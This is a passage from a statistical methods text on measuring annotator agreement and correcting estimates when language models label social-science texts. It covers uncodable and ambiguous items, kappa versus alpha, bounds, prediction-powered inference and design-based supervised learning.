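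The two measures are almost equal here because both annotators used each category equally often. They differ more when one annotator abstains more than the other, because kappa calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies, while alpha pools everyone's labels. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* criticizes kappa's approach because it penalizes annotators for using the categories in the same proportions.

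### How alpha handles missing values

Cohen's kappa needs a label from both annotators for every item, but Krippendorff's alpha needs only two labels per item, from any annotators. If an item has m labels, alpha weights each pair of them by 1/(m − 1) so that items with many labels don't have too much influence. It excludes items with a single label because there is nothing to compare that label with.

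*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* works through a case with four observers and 12 units. The observers supplied 41 of the 48 possible labels, and one unit had only one label, which leaves 40 labels to compare. The weighted mismatches add up to 4, and 608/39 would be expected by chance, so alpha is 1 − 39 × 4/608, or 0.743. The calculation uses 11 of the units, while a method that required complete data would have used only eight.

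Treating a label as missing is a good approach when no coder produced one. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) chose alpha partly because the models occasionally returned invalid codes, which the researchers could then treat as missing. The approach is also reasonable when a team divides the work and each person reads only some of the items.

A "cannot code" label differs from a missing one because an annotator read the text and reached a judgment about it. Suppose three annotators label a report "yes", "yes" and "cannot code". If the researcher enters the third label as missing, the remaining two match and the report counts as full agreement. If the researcher treats "cannot code" as a category, only one of the three pairs of labels matches. Software won't warn the researcher about this, because a blank cell looks the same whatever the reason for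 it.

Even true process failures can distort alpha if they happen more often on hard items. In the German survey study described earlier, GPT-4o gave no valid code to most of the answers that belonged under *no reason*. Entering those answers as missing would have removed many of the items the model handled worst from the calculation.

### Four ways to treat "cannot code"

| Treatment | Reports used | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Question |
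|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it as a category | 100 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 | Do the annotators apply the whole scheme alike? |
| Treat it as missing | 70 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.71 | When both find a report codable, do they agree on violence? |
| Merge it into "no" | 100 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.58 | Do they agree on which reports describe violence? |
| Make it a separate variable | 100 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.38 | Do they agree on which reports are codable? |

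**Treating "cannot code" as a category**, as in the calculation above, gives every kind of disagreement equal weight. A split between "yes" and "no" counts as much as a split between "no" and "cannot code", although the first may matter far more to the study.

The researcher can treat "uncodable" as missing data and drop the 30 reports that at least one annotator gave that label. The annotators agree on 60 of the remaining 70, or 0.857. Each labeled 35 of the 70 "yes" and 35 "no", so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.857 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.71. Alpha is 0.72.

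The phrase "we excluded uncodable items" leaves unclear which items were dropped. A researcher might drop only the 10 reports that both annotators called uncodable and keep the 20 that only one of them did. The annotators then agree on 60 of the remaining 90 reports, and kappa is 0.44.

If "cannot code" is merged into "no", the annotators agree on "yes" for 30 reports and on "no" for 50. Those 50 include the 10 that both called uncodable and the 10 on which they had split between "no" and "cannot code". Observed agreement is 0.80. Each annotator has 40 "yes" and 60 "no" labels, so chance agreement is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, and kappa is 0.28/0.48, or 0.58.

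Merging suits a study that only counts reports describing violence. Merging also raised agreement in Murin's hospital data. The 0.58 figure doesn't support a claim about peaceful protests, because the merged "no" includes reports that don't describe what anyone did.

To measure agreement on codability as a separate variable, the researcher recodes "yes" and "no" as "codable". Both annotators find 70 reports codable, both find 10 uncodable, and they disagree on 20. Observed agreement is again 0.80, but each annotator calls 80 percent of the reports codable, so chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

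Kappa and alpha can also diverge on this last variable. If annotator A had chosen "cannot code" in all 20 splits, A would have used the code 30 times and B only 10. Chance agreement under kappa would fall to 0.66 and kappa would rise to 0.41, even though A would be abstaining three times as often as B. Alpha would stay at 0.38. Since a model and a person can easily differ in how readily they abstain, alpha is the safer choice for codability.

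Taken together, the 0.71 and the 0.38 show that these annotators agree fairly well on what violence is but poorly on when a report contains too little information to judge. The researcher should revise the entry for "cannot code", not the definition of violence.

### Why dropping hard items flatters reliability

How researchers treat uncodable items can decide whether a study passes the usual reliability test. In the humanitarian study, the researchers followed Krippendorff's thresholds, under which an alpha of at least 0.80 is reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 is tentative, and anything lower is unreliable. By these thresholds, the same protest labels are unreliable when "cannot code" counts as a category and tentative when the researcher drops those reports.

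Dropping uncodable reports raises measured reliability because the dropped reports are not random. The annotators agreed on 86 percent of the reports they kept and 33 percent of the dropped ones. A report that one careful reader finds uncodable is also likely to divide readers who must choose between "yes" and "no". If the annotators had been forced to choose on the 30 dropped reports and had agreed on half of them, as they would by tossing coins, they would have agreed on 75 of the 100 reports and kappa would be about 0.50.

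Annotators can also raise the figure by abstaining more. Suppose that on each of the 10 reports where they split between "yes" and "no", one of them had chosen "cannot code" instead. They would then agree on all 60 reports left after dropping, giving a kappa of 1.00. Kappa for codability would fall from 0.38 to 0.20, while kappa for the three categories would barely change, from 0.53 to 0.54. So a researcher who compares two models only on the items that each one coded may choose the model that abstains more on difficult texts.

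Keeping "cannot code" as a category inflates measured reliability when annotators agree about which items belong in it. In Krippendorff's 86 cases, that agreement could hide near-chance agreement on the categories that mattered. Dropping the uncodable items inflates reliability when annotators disagree about which items those are. A researcher usually has to calculate reliability both ways to find out which problem applies.

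Dropping reports also limits the 0.71 to agreement on reports that both annotators found codable, but the final data set will normally contain every report that the study's main annotator found codable. In the example, annotator A labeled 80 reports "yes" or "no", and B called 10 of those uncodable. The 0.71 does not cover those 10, although A's labels for them go into the results.

### Rare categories and the dispute over alpha

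Codability and the merged variable both have 80 percent raw agreement, but their kappas are 0.38 and 0.58. The difference comes entirely from chance agreement, which rises as one category dominates and lowers kappa for the same raw agreement. Residual codes are often rare, so this affects them more than most codes, but it also affects rare substantive categories.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, regards such results as a defect in the measures. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters classify 125 people by whether they have some trait. Both say "present" for 118 people, and they disagree about the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4 percent, but Scott's pi, which is nearly identical to alpha for two annotators, is −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

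Gwet objects that kappa and pi calculate chance agreement as if annotators assigned every label at random. In practice, an annotator knows the answer for most items and guesses on the rest, and only the guesses can produce agreement by luck. Nobody can observe which labels were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the labels are spread. If p is the average share of "present" labels, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 for a lopsided one. Two annotators guessing between two options agree half the time, so chance agreement is half that estimate, or 2p(1 − p). Using this value in kappa's formula gives Gwet's *AC1*, which is 0.94 for the 125 people. For codability in the protest example, chance agreement falls from 0.68 to 0.32, and AC1 is 0.71, compared with a kappa of 0.38.

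Suppose, using Gwet's model, that two annotators check chatbot replies for harmful content. Each is right 95 percent of the time on both harmful and harmless replies, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 90.5 percent of replies, regardless of how many are harmful.

| Harmful replies | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of "harmful" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
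| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 68% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 50% |
| 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 0.89 | 28% |

The annotators behave the same way in every row, which supports Gwet's complaint that kappa makes good annotators look bad. But as the last column shows, most "harmful" labels are false alarms when 2 percent of replies are harmful, so a researcher who analyzed the replies with that label would mostly be studying harmless ones. Kappa falls along with the quality of those labels, while AC1 rises slightly.

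Krippendorff defends alpha on related grounds. *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) argues that when labels hardly vary, the data carry little information about reliability. It proposes measures of that information, comparable to the power of a statistical test. On this view, the 118 matching labels show little about whether the raters can tell "present" from "absent", because raters who labeled everybody "present" would have matched too.

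Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, reply that the problem persists even in data that are informative enough by Krippendorff's criteria. They also argue that chance agreement should rise with difficulty, because people guess more on hard tasks. In their studies, estimated chance agreement rose with difficulty under AC1 but fell under alpha. They conclude that alpha's estimate mostly reflects the skew of the labels.

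Much of the dispute is about what reliability means. Feng and Zhao want to know whether coders can give consistent results. They reject Krippendorff's definition of reliability as the ability to rely on data for a given purpose, because they say it is about researchers and not coders. The table suggests that AC1 better measures whether coders are consistent, while alpha better measures whether the data can be relied on. The second is usually more important to someone about to analyze the labels, so a low alpha for a rare category deserves attention even when AC1 is high. The high AC1 is still useful, since it suggests that retraining the annotators may help less than having people recheck every item that received the rare label.

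Researchers still disagree about which reliability coefficient to use. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes growing criticism of kappa and alpha since 2013, and cites a comparison in which 20 indices gave significantly different results on the same data sets. Because there are so many options, a researcher should choose the coefficient before seeing the results.

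More items also help, although they make the estimate of alpha more precise, not higher. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* recommends, as a rule of thumb, a sample large enough for each code to produce at least five agreements by chance. If both annotators use a code for a share p of the items, that takes 5/p² items. A code used for 20 percent of items needs 125, slightly more than the example has, and one used for 5 percent needs 2,000. Few pilots are that large, so the reliability estimate for a rare residual code will often be uncertain.

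### Agreement on response sets

When annotators list every option they consider defensible, two answers can match in part. One annotator may give the police-line report *no violence* alone, while another gives it both *no violence* and *violence against other people*. The *MASI distance*, which Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, introduced, scores such pairs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common:

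distance = 1 − J × W.

J is the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. W is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they share no labels.

| First set | Second set | J | W | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violence | No violence | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No violence | No violence, against people | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
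| No violence, against people | Against people, against property | 1/3 | 1/3 | 8/9 |
| No violence | Against people | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty | Against people | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty | Empty | 0/0 | – | 0 by convention |

The observed disagreement in alpha is the average of these distances, and the expected disagreement is the average distance between sets paired at random across items.

The last row needs a convention because J is 0/0 when both sets are empty. Tamme and colleagues set the distance to zero, so that two empty sets count as perfect agreement. The Jaccard function in NLTK, a widely used Python library for language processing, divides by the number of labels in either set without checking for zero, so it raises an error when both sets are empty. The MASI function in Abydos, another Python library, returns a similarity of 1 for identical inputs, including two empty sets. A researcher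 who gets the NLTK error may be tempted to delete the empty sets, which amounts to treating them as missing.

Including empty code sets can change alpha a lot. Suppose two annotators code 100 passages, and the same 30 are empty in both sets of answers. For the other 70, each annotator assigns one code per passage and uses five codes equally often, and the two agree on 45. Alpha is 0.69 with the empty sets included and 0.56 without them. The higher figure is appropriate for the task as a whole if the annotators read the 30 passages and found nothing relevant. If the software lost those answers from both annotators, the researcher should report the lower figure.

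Empty sets cause another problem when the codebook has no rule for reports that lack the information needed to code them. For the pension march, one annotator might list all three categories because the text rules none out, while another might list none because the text supports none. Both mean that the report doesn't describe the marchers' conduct, yet the MASI distance between their answers is 1, the largest possible. Asking about codability first avoids this, since annotators then give response sets only for reports that contain enough information.

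### Runs of one model are not independent annotators

Running a model three times and calculating alpha across the runs takes little effort. The result measures the model's stability, which is useful, but researchers sometimes present it as if three annotators had agreed. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* distinguishes stability from *reproducibility*, which requires different observers to work independently from the same instructions. Intercoder reliability refers to reproducibility. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, likewise define it by the decisions of independent judges.

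Agreement between independent annotators is evidence about the codebook, because when people with different habits and assumptions choose the same label, the most likely common cause is the text and the written rule. Two runs of one model also share the same training, so they can agree because of an assumption that isn't in the codebook.

Tamme and colleagues found that, on one shared codebook, alpha between three runs of the same model averaged 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model. Alpha between different models was about 0.69. These figures don't include human readers, so even the agreement between different models is not evidence that the codes are right.

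Pooling repeated runs of a model with other annotators can inflate agreement, because alpha compares every label an item receives with every other. If a researcher adds ten runs of a model to the labels of two people, each item has 66 pairs of labels. Of these, 45 compare the model with itself, 20 compare it with a person, and one compares the two people. If the runs agree with each other 95 percent of the time and the other pairs agree 70 percent of the time, raw agreement will be about 87 percent. The researcher should first reduce the runs to one label per item, for instance by majority vote, and report the runs' stability separately.

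Different models make better substitutes for independent annotators than repeated runs of one model, but how well they agree depends on the task. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.23 between models and 0.57 between people. The gap was widest on the task people found easiest, deciding whether a text described people singing in synchrony, where kappa was 0.27 between models and 0.92 between people. Low agreement between models therefore doesn't prove that a codebook is unclear, just as stable results across runs of one model don't prove that it is clear.

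### What a study should report

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of counts for each combination of the annotators' labels, with the residual codes kept separate. It takes up little space, and a reader can calculate every figure in this section from it. With more than two annotators, the researcher can publish the pooled counts used to calculate alpha, which are nearly as useful, or the labels themselves.

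A study should also report the following figures, shown here for the protest example.

| Figure | In the example |
|---|---|
| Share of items that each annotator called uncodable | 20 percent and 20 percent |
| Number of process failures, counted separately | None |
| Agreement on codability | 80 percent, alpha 0.38 |
| Agreement on the substantive categories where both annotators used one | 86 percent, alpha 0.72, from 70 of 100 reports |
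| Agreement on the whole scheme | 70 percent, alpha 0.53 |
| Agreement on each label | 75 percent for "yes", 75 for "no", 50 for "cannot code" |
| Agreement between runs of the same model, if there is one | Reported separately |

The agreement on each label is twice the number of items on which both annotators used it, divided by the total number of times the two used it. For "cannot code", that is 2 × 10/(20 + 20) = 0.5, so when one annotator calls a report uncodable, the other agrees only half the time. This measure equals one annotator's F1 score with the other as the reference.

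Each coefficient needs a confidence interval, usually calculated with the *bootstrap*. The researcher draws many random samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the coefficient for each one. In an example with five observers and 40 newspaper articles, Hayes and Krippendorff got an alpha of 0.76 with a 95 percent interval of 0.71 to 0.81, and about a 95 percent chance that the true value was below 0.80. For codability in the protest example, the interval runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.60, so 100 reports are too few to show much more than poor to moderate agreement. If the items are sentences from the same articles or answers from the same interviews, the researcher should resample whole articles or interviews, because items from one source tend to be similarly difficult.

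## Estimating from labels that include uncodable items

Most studies report a percentage or a comparison, and uncodable items can change both. Suppose the protest study compares a daily newspaper with a news agency, using 1,000 reports from each. Every report covers a protest that took place, and the researcher wants to know how many of those protests were violent. In both sources, half of the codable reports are labeled "yes". But the agency's reports are shorter, and 40 percent of them are uncodable because they don't describe the protesters' conduct, compared with 10 percent of the newspaper's.

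| Treatment of uncodable reports | Newspaper | Agency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as "no" | 450 of 1,000, or 45% | 300 of 1,000, or 30% | 15 points |
| Drop them | 450 of 900, or 50% | 300 of 600, or 50% | None |
| Allow either answer | 45 to 55% | 30 to 70% | −25 to 25 points |

The 15-point gap comes entirely from counting the uncodable reports as "no". The 45 and 30 percent figures correctly measure a different quantity, the share of all reports that describe violence.

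Dropping the uncodable reports removes the gap, but this is right only if half of the protests they describe were violent, as in the other reports. That seems unlikely, because reporters are more likely to mention protesters' conduct when somebody breaks a window. If only 10 percent of the protests in the uncodable reports were violent, the true share of violent protests would be 46 percent for the newspaper and 34 percent for the agency, and dropping those reports would hide a real gap of 12 points.

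The last row gives *worst-case bounds*. The lower bound treats every uncodable report as "no" and the upper bound treats every one as "yes", so the distance between them equals the uncodable share. The true figure must lie between them, whatever happened at those protests. Here the bounds are too wide to show which source covers more violent protests. If instead 70 percent of the newspaper's codable reports and 30 percent of the agency's described violence, the bounds would be 63 to 73 percent and 18 to 58 percent respectively, and the newspaper's figure would be higher by at least 5 points.

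### Assumptions about missing answers

Statisticians treat this as a missing-data problem. Dropping items is safe if the chance that an answer is missing doesn't depend on the answer. *Partial Identification under MNAR Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) describes data as *missing not at random* when the chance of observing an outcome depends on the outcome itself. It cites a study of earnings surveys in which people with very low or very high earnings were the most likely not to answer. It also cites a count in which nearly 40 percent of top economics papers reported missing data, and about 70 percent of those dropped the affected observations.

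The economist Charles Manski made worst-case bounds a standard alternative in work that began in 1989. He wanted researchers to establish what they can learn from the data alone before adding untestable assumptions. The survey statistician William Cochran had considered similar bounds by 1953, but gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful.

Kline and Santos (2010), in *Sensitivity to Missing Data Assumptions*, offer an intermediate approach, in which the researcher limits how far the missing outcomes may differ from the observed ones. For yes-or-no labels, their measure of distance is the difference between the share of "yes" among the missing outcomes and the share among the observed ones. The next table applies a few limits to the newspaper and the agency.

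| Largest allowed difference between uncodable and codable reports | Newspaper | Agency | Difference between sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 points | 49 to 51% | 46 to 54% | −5 to 5 points |
| 20 points | 48 to 52% | 42 to 58% | −10 to 10 points |
| 50 points | 45 to 55% | 30 to 70% | −25 to 25 points |

The first row is the same as dropping the reports, and the last is the worst case. A table like this also shows how different the uncodable items would have to be to overturn a result. A reader who knows the subject can judge whether such a difference is plausible.

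### Bounds for items with no single right label

Manski's bounds assume that the missing answer exists. The pensioners' march either was or wasn't violent, even if we can't tell from the report. A tie, such as the police-line report, has no single right answer. Nakamura and colleagues found in their replications that models often disagree on the same texts as people, and they propose *ambiguity-aware bounds* for ties. These are calculated the same way, but they give the range of results that defensible readings of the texts would produce.

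Suppose there are N texts and a yes-or-no question. Let Ŷᵢ be the label for text i, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let Aᵢ be 1 if the text is ambiguous and 0 otherwise. The unambiguous texts contribute the same number of "yes" labels under every reading, and each ambiguous text can add either 0 or 1. The share of "yes" therefore lies between

(1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ and (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ + Aᵢ].

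To use this formula directly, someone would have to read every text and decide whether it is ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues avoid that by using disagreement between models as a first guess, Âᵢ, and having people check a random sample. If Sᵢ is 1 for a sampled text and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance of being sampled, they replace Aᵢ with

Ãᵢ = Âᵢ + (Sᵢ/π)(Aᵢ − Âᵢ).

For example, suppose models label 10,000 protest reports, and the majority label is "violence" for 3,000 of them. The models disagree on 1,500 reports, of which 700 have the majority label "violence". A person then reads 500 of the 10,000 reports, chosen at random, so π is 0.05 and each sampled report represents 20.

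| Reports in the sample of 500 | Number | Ambiguous, according to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree, majority says "violence" | 35 | 20 |
| Models disagree, majority says "no violence" | 40 | 25 |
| Models agree on "violence" | 115 | 5 |
| Models agree on "no violence" | 310 | 12 |

The reader finds that 30 of the 75 disputed reports are clear and that 17 of the undisputed ones are ambiguous. The correction is therefore 20 × (17 − 30), or −260, which reduces the estimated number of ambiguous reports from 1,500 to 1,240. The same calculation for reports labeled "violence" gives 700 + 20 × (5 − 15), or 500. The lower bound is (3,000 − 500)/10,000, or 25.0 percent, and the upper bound is 12.4 points higher, at 37.4 percent.

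In this example, most of the information comes from the reader. Adding the models' disagreements to the random sample reduces the margin of error for the ambiguous share from 2.9 points to about 2.7. The sample also includes ambiguous reports on which the models agree.

The method requires the researcher to draw the sample at random with known probabilities, which can be higher for disputed texts. The possible labels must have a lowest and a highest value. The formula also assumes that the labels of unambiguous texts are correct. Nakamura and colleagues relax this last assumption in an extended version, in which the readers also correct wrong labels in the sample and the researcher uses the same weighting to extend those corrections to the full collection.

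The readers must also be able to recognize ambiguous texts, which is probably the hardest requirement. Missing an ambiguous text does more harm than calling a clear one ambiguous, because it can make the bounds too narrow, while the opposite mistake only widens them. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend treating a text as ambiguous whenever the reader can't rule out another defensible label.

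### When ambiguity reverses a comparison

The bounds also work for regression. In an ordinary linear regression, each text's label contributes to a coefficient with a fixed weight, which may be positive or negative. To find the highest possible coefficient, the researcher gives the ambiguous texts with positive weights the label 1 and those with negative weights the label 0. Reversing these labels gives the lowest. In the comparison of the two sources, this method produces the 25-point difference by counting all of the newspaper's uncodable reports as violent and none of the agency's.

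Nakamura and colleagues applied this method to a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue in United Nations speeches. The study's definition refers to both existential threats and the authority of the Security Council. One borderline passage called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but didn't mention the Council. The researchers read a random 200 of the roughly 4,500 passages and judged 24 ambiguous.

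They then estimated how the permanent members of the Security Council and small island states differed from other countries. Using the models' majority labels directly gave fairly precise estimates, as did a standard correction for labeling errors. The bounds were much wider, and other defensible readings of the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of a coefficient. Only 12 percent of the passages were ambiguous, but clear examples of the concept were also rare, as the replications had shown.

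One of the three researchers made the final decision on every passage that any of them had found ambiguous or that they had labeled differently. Another reader might have found more or less ambiguity, so a study that uses these bounds should also report how well its readers agree on what is ambiguous.

Researchers can instead pick one annotator's label at random for each text, repeat the analysis many times and combine the results. This is reasonable if one label is right and they don't know which. Nakamura and colleagues object that, for ties, this weights each reading by how many annotators happened to choose it. If two of three annotators call the police-line report violent, the analysis treats it as two-thirds violent, which neither reading of the codebook supports.

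### Correcting a model's labeling errors

Bounds account for items that have no definite label, but not for the model's errors on items that do. The two main corrections for these errors, *prediction-powered inference* and *design-based supervised learning*, combine the model's labels for the whole collection with reference labels for a random sample.

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. As *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes it, the researcher first runs the analysis on the model's labels and then repairs the result. Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, give the steps for a percentage:

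1. Calculate the share of "yes" among the model's labels for all N items.
2. In a random sample of n items, average the model's label minus the reference label. This average is the *rectifier*.
3. Subtract the rectifier from the first share.

The margin of error for a 95 percent interval is 1.96 × √(σ²_f/N + σ²_d/n), where σ²_f is the variance of the model's labels and σ²_d is the variance of the differences in step 2.

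Suppose a model labels 30 percent of 10,000 reports "violence". People label a random 400 of them and find that the model wrongly applied the label to 36 and missed 8. The rectifier is (36 − 8)/400, or 7 points. Subtracting it from 30 percent gives a corrected estimate of 23 percent, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The uncorrected estimate would be 30 percent with a margin of only 0.9 points, an interval well above the corrected estimate. The 400 reference labels alone would also have given 23 percent, but with a margin of 4.1 points. Adding the model's labels improves precision about as much as labeling another 220 reports by hand.

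The gain depends on how common the category is. For a category that covers a share p of the items, this correction is more precise than the hand labels alone only if the model's error rate is below roughly p(1 − p). This threshold is about 18 percent in this example. For a code that covers 5 percent of the items, the threshold is just under 5 percent, so even a model with 95 percent accuracy would add almost nothing.

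Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced design-based supervised learning, which they developed mainly for regressions. The researcher first trains a statistical model to predict the reference label from the language model's label and other information, such as the length of the report. Each report then gets a *pseudo-outcome*:

prediction + (R/π) × (reference label − prediction),

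where R is 1 if people labeled the report and 0 if they didn't, and π is the chance that they would. With 400 of 10,000 reports sampled, π is 0.04. If the prediction is 0.7, a report that people didn't read keeps the value 0.7. A sampled report gets 0.7 + 25 × 0.3, or 8.2, if its reference label is "violence", and −16.8 if it isn't. These numbers make no sense as labels for individual reports, but the errors cancel on average, so the researcher can use them as the outcome in a regression. To keep the predictions from fitting the sample too closely, the researcher makes each one with a model trained on other reports.

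The correction works even if the language model is badly biased, as long as every report has a known, nonzero chance of being sampled. A better language model only makes the result more precise. Egami and colleagues used a simulation to show why some correction is needed. The labels were 90 percent accurate, but the regression's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

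In a test on misinformation, a language model with 78 percent accuracy misestimated the share of misinformation by 9 points. Correcting the estimate with 100 hand labels removed the bias and left a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand labels alone. On toxicity, where the model was only 57 percent accurate, the correction also removed the bias, but its typical error of 4.9 points was barely better than the 5.0 for the hand labels alone.

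### Why the corrections need a definite label

Both formulas require a reference label for every sampled item, because they calculate the difference between that label and another number. The codebook doesn't supply a label for the police-line report. Halterman and Keith explicitly assume that each document has one correct label under the codebook and that an expert can find it, which, they note, "rules out truly ambiguous documents". Egami and colleagues warn that accurate reference labels may not be feasible in some settings.

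People will often label uncodable items anyway. Suppose that 40 of the 400 sampled reports are ties and that people labeled 12 of them "violence", in addition to 80 clear cases of violence. The corrected estimate is then 23 percent. It would have been 20 percent if the labelers had always chosen "no violence" for ties, and 30 percent if they had always chosen "violence". If the model splits the 40 ties evenly, each of these two estimates has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so their confidence intervals don't overlap. The correction estimates very well how these particular people label ties, but its margin of error doesn't include how much the result depends on their choices.

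Removing the ties from the sample still gives the wrong estimate. Suppose the model wrongly labels 25 of the remaining 360 reports "violence" and misses 5, so the rectifier is 5.6 points. Subtracting that from 30 percent gives 24.4 percent, but the true share among the 360 is 80/360, or 22.2 percent, because the model's 30 percent still includes its labels for ties. To estimate the share among codable reports, the researcher has to correct both the total number of violent reports and the total number of codable ones, then divide the first by the second.

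Researchers can include uncodable items in their estimates if the codebook gives those items a code. The report on the pension march has a definite reference label, *conduct not described*, and the researcher can correct the share of that code like any other. The same is true of ties if annotators can record them as "both defensible". Nakamura and colleagues' estimated bounds apply the same kind of correction to the question of whether a text is ambiguous. The method still needs a definite answer to that question, but two readers may find it easier to agree that a report is a tie than to agree on how to break it.

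A researcher can also have someone settle the disputed cases. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the correction to projects in which ordinary annotators label a sample and an expert reviews only part of it. The method first corrects the annotators' labels using the expert's decisions, then corrects the model's labels using the corrected annotations. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using the expert's labels alone, provided that the annotators' labels were informative.

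The expert must review a random sample of the items on which annotators agree, as well as the items on which they disagree. Otherwise, the researcher can't tell how often both annotators made the same mistake. Many projects send the expert only the disagreements, which invalidates the method. For subjective tasks, Chew and Williams define the correct label as whatever the expert procedure would assign. The estimate therefore depends on how that procedure breaks ties, and readers can evaluate it only if the researcher publishes the tie-breaking rule.

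### An incomplete definition survives the corrections

The reference labels can also be wrong because the codebook leaves something out. Halterman and Keith point out that established codebooks define even "protest" differently. ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence and protest, excludes events at which the protesters are violent, while another definition includes riots. ACLED also excludes individual acts of self-harm, so it would not count a man setting himself on fire outside parliament as a protest.

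Halterman and Keith simulated a study of how peaceful protests affect the vote against a government. In their simulation, peaceful protests raise that vote and violent events lower it. The complete codebook excludes violent events from the protest category. The incomplete one doesn't mention violence, so the simulated experts and language model both label violent events as protests. Under Halterman and Keith's settings, about a quarter of the events labeled as protests with the incomplete codebook are violent.

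They gave the correction 1,000 expert labels and 10,000 model labels, varied the model's error rate from 20 percent down to zero, and repeated the simulation 250 times. With the complete codebook, the corrected estimates were centered on the true effect at every error rate, and a more accurate model made them more precise. With the incomplete codebook, the estimates were biased at every error rate, even zero, because the definition the model applied mixed two kinds of event with opposite effects.

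The simulation used no real texts or language models, and its experts applied the written rules exactly, so this result follows from the set-up. It doesn't show how large the bias is in real studies, which depends on how common the misclassified events are and how much they affect the outcome.

The experts' definition matters more than the model's, because the correction pulls the estimate toward the experts' labels. The correction can still remove the bias if the experts apply the full definition and the model gets only the word "protest", but it adds bias if only the model gets the full definition. Halterman and Keith nevertheless advise against relying on an expert's unwritten definition, since nobody else could reproduce the labels.

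### How models and prompts change conclusions

Researchers who use a model's labels without correction can get different results by choosing another model or rewording the prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, use the term *LLM hacking* for cases where these choices lead to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 social science tasks, with at least five prompts for most tasks. They tested 2,361 comparisons between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each, they checked whether the model's labels led to the same conclusion about statistical significance as human labels.

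| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where the human labels showed none | 26% | 26% |
| Missed a difference that the human labels showed | 32% | 59% |
| Found a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |
| Average error in the size of correctly found differences | 41% | 77% |

The overall risk is the sum of the first three rows divided by two, which gives equal weight to comparisons with and without a real difference. Of the 18 models, GPT-4o had the lowest risk and Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest, had the highest. GPT-4o missed far fewer real differences than Llama-3.2-1B but reported false ones just as often.

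A researcher who wanted a wrong result could have picked models and prompts from the study to find a significant difference in 94 percent of the comparisons that had none, hide 98 percent of the real differences, or reverse 68 percent of them. Even with only the seven best models, the researcher could have found a significant difference in about 70 percent of the comparisons that had none and hidden about 68 percent of the real differences.

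High accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but didn't remove it. On one task, labels with an F1 of 96 percent still led to wrong conclusions in 16 percent of the comparisons. Agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk. The risk was highest, approaching 70 percent, for results close to the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05.

Part of that last finding reflects how Baumann and colleagues define an error. When a result is barely significant, changing a few labels can make it gain or lose significance, so a second team of people might also have reached the opposite conclusion. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their human results are only estimates, but their risk figures changed little when they allowed for this. The models are also out of date, and current ones would probably miss fewer real differences.

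They also removed every text on which the human annotators disagreed. This left out the hardest items, so the 31 percent doesn't include whatever ties would have added. They turned tasks with several categories into comparisons of one category with all the others, which counts any residual code as "no". If one group of texts has more uncodable items than the other, counting them this way can by itself create a gap between the groups, as it did for the newspaper and the agency.

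Baumann and colleagues also tested several remedies. When they used 100 human labels alone, they found false differences in about 10 percent of the comparisons that had none. When they added a model's labels without a correction, the rate was 30 to 38 percent. Design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference, reduced false findings to about the rate for human labels alone, but the share of real differences they missed was up to 60 percentage points higher than with the uncorrected mixture. On average, 1,000 human labels alone did best, with an overall risk of about 20 percent.

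This appears to contradict Egami and colleagues, who found that adding a model's labels improved on the human ones. But their gains were often small, and they measured the typical error of an estimate, not whether it crossed a significance threshold. Halterman and Keith note that researchers don't yet know which correction works best in samples of realistic size. Once the reference labels exist, researchers can calculate the estimate with and without the model's labels without more hand-labeling. If the corrected interval is no narrower than the one from the human labels alone, the model's labels aren't helping.

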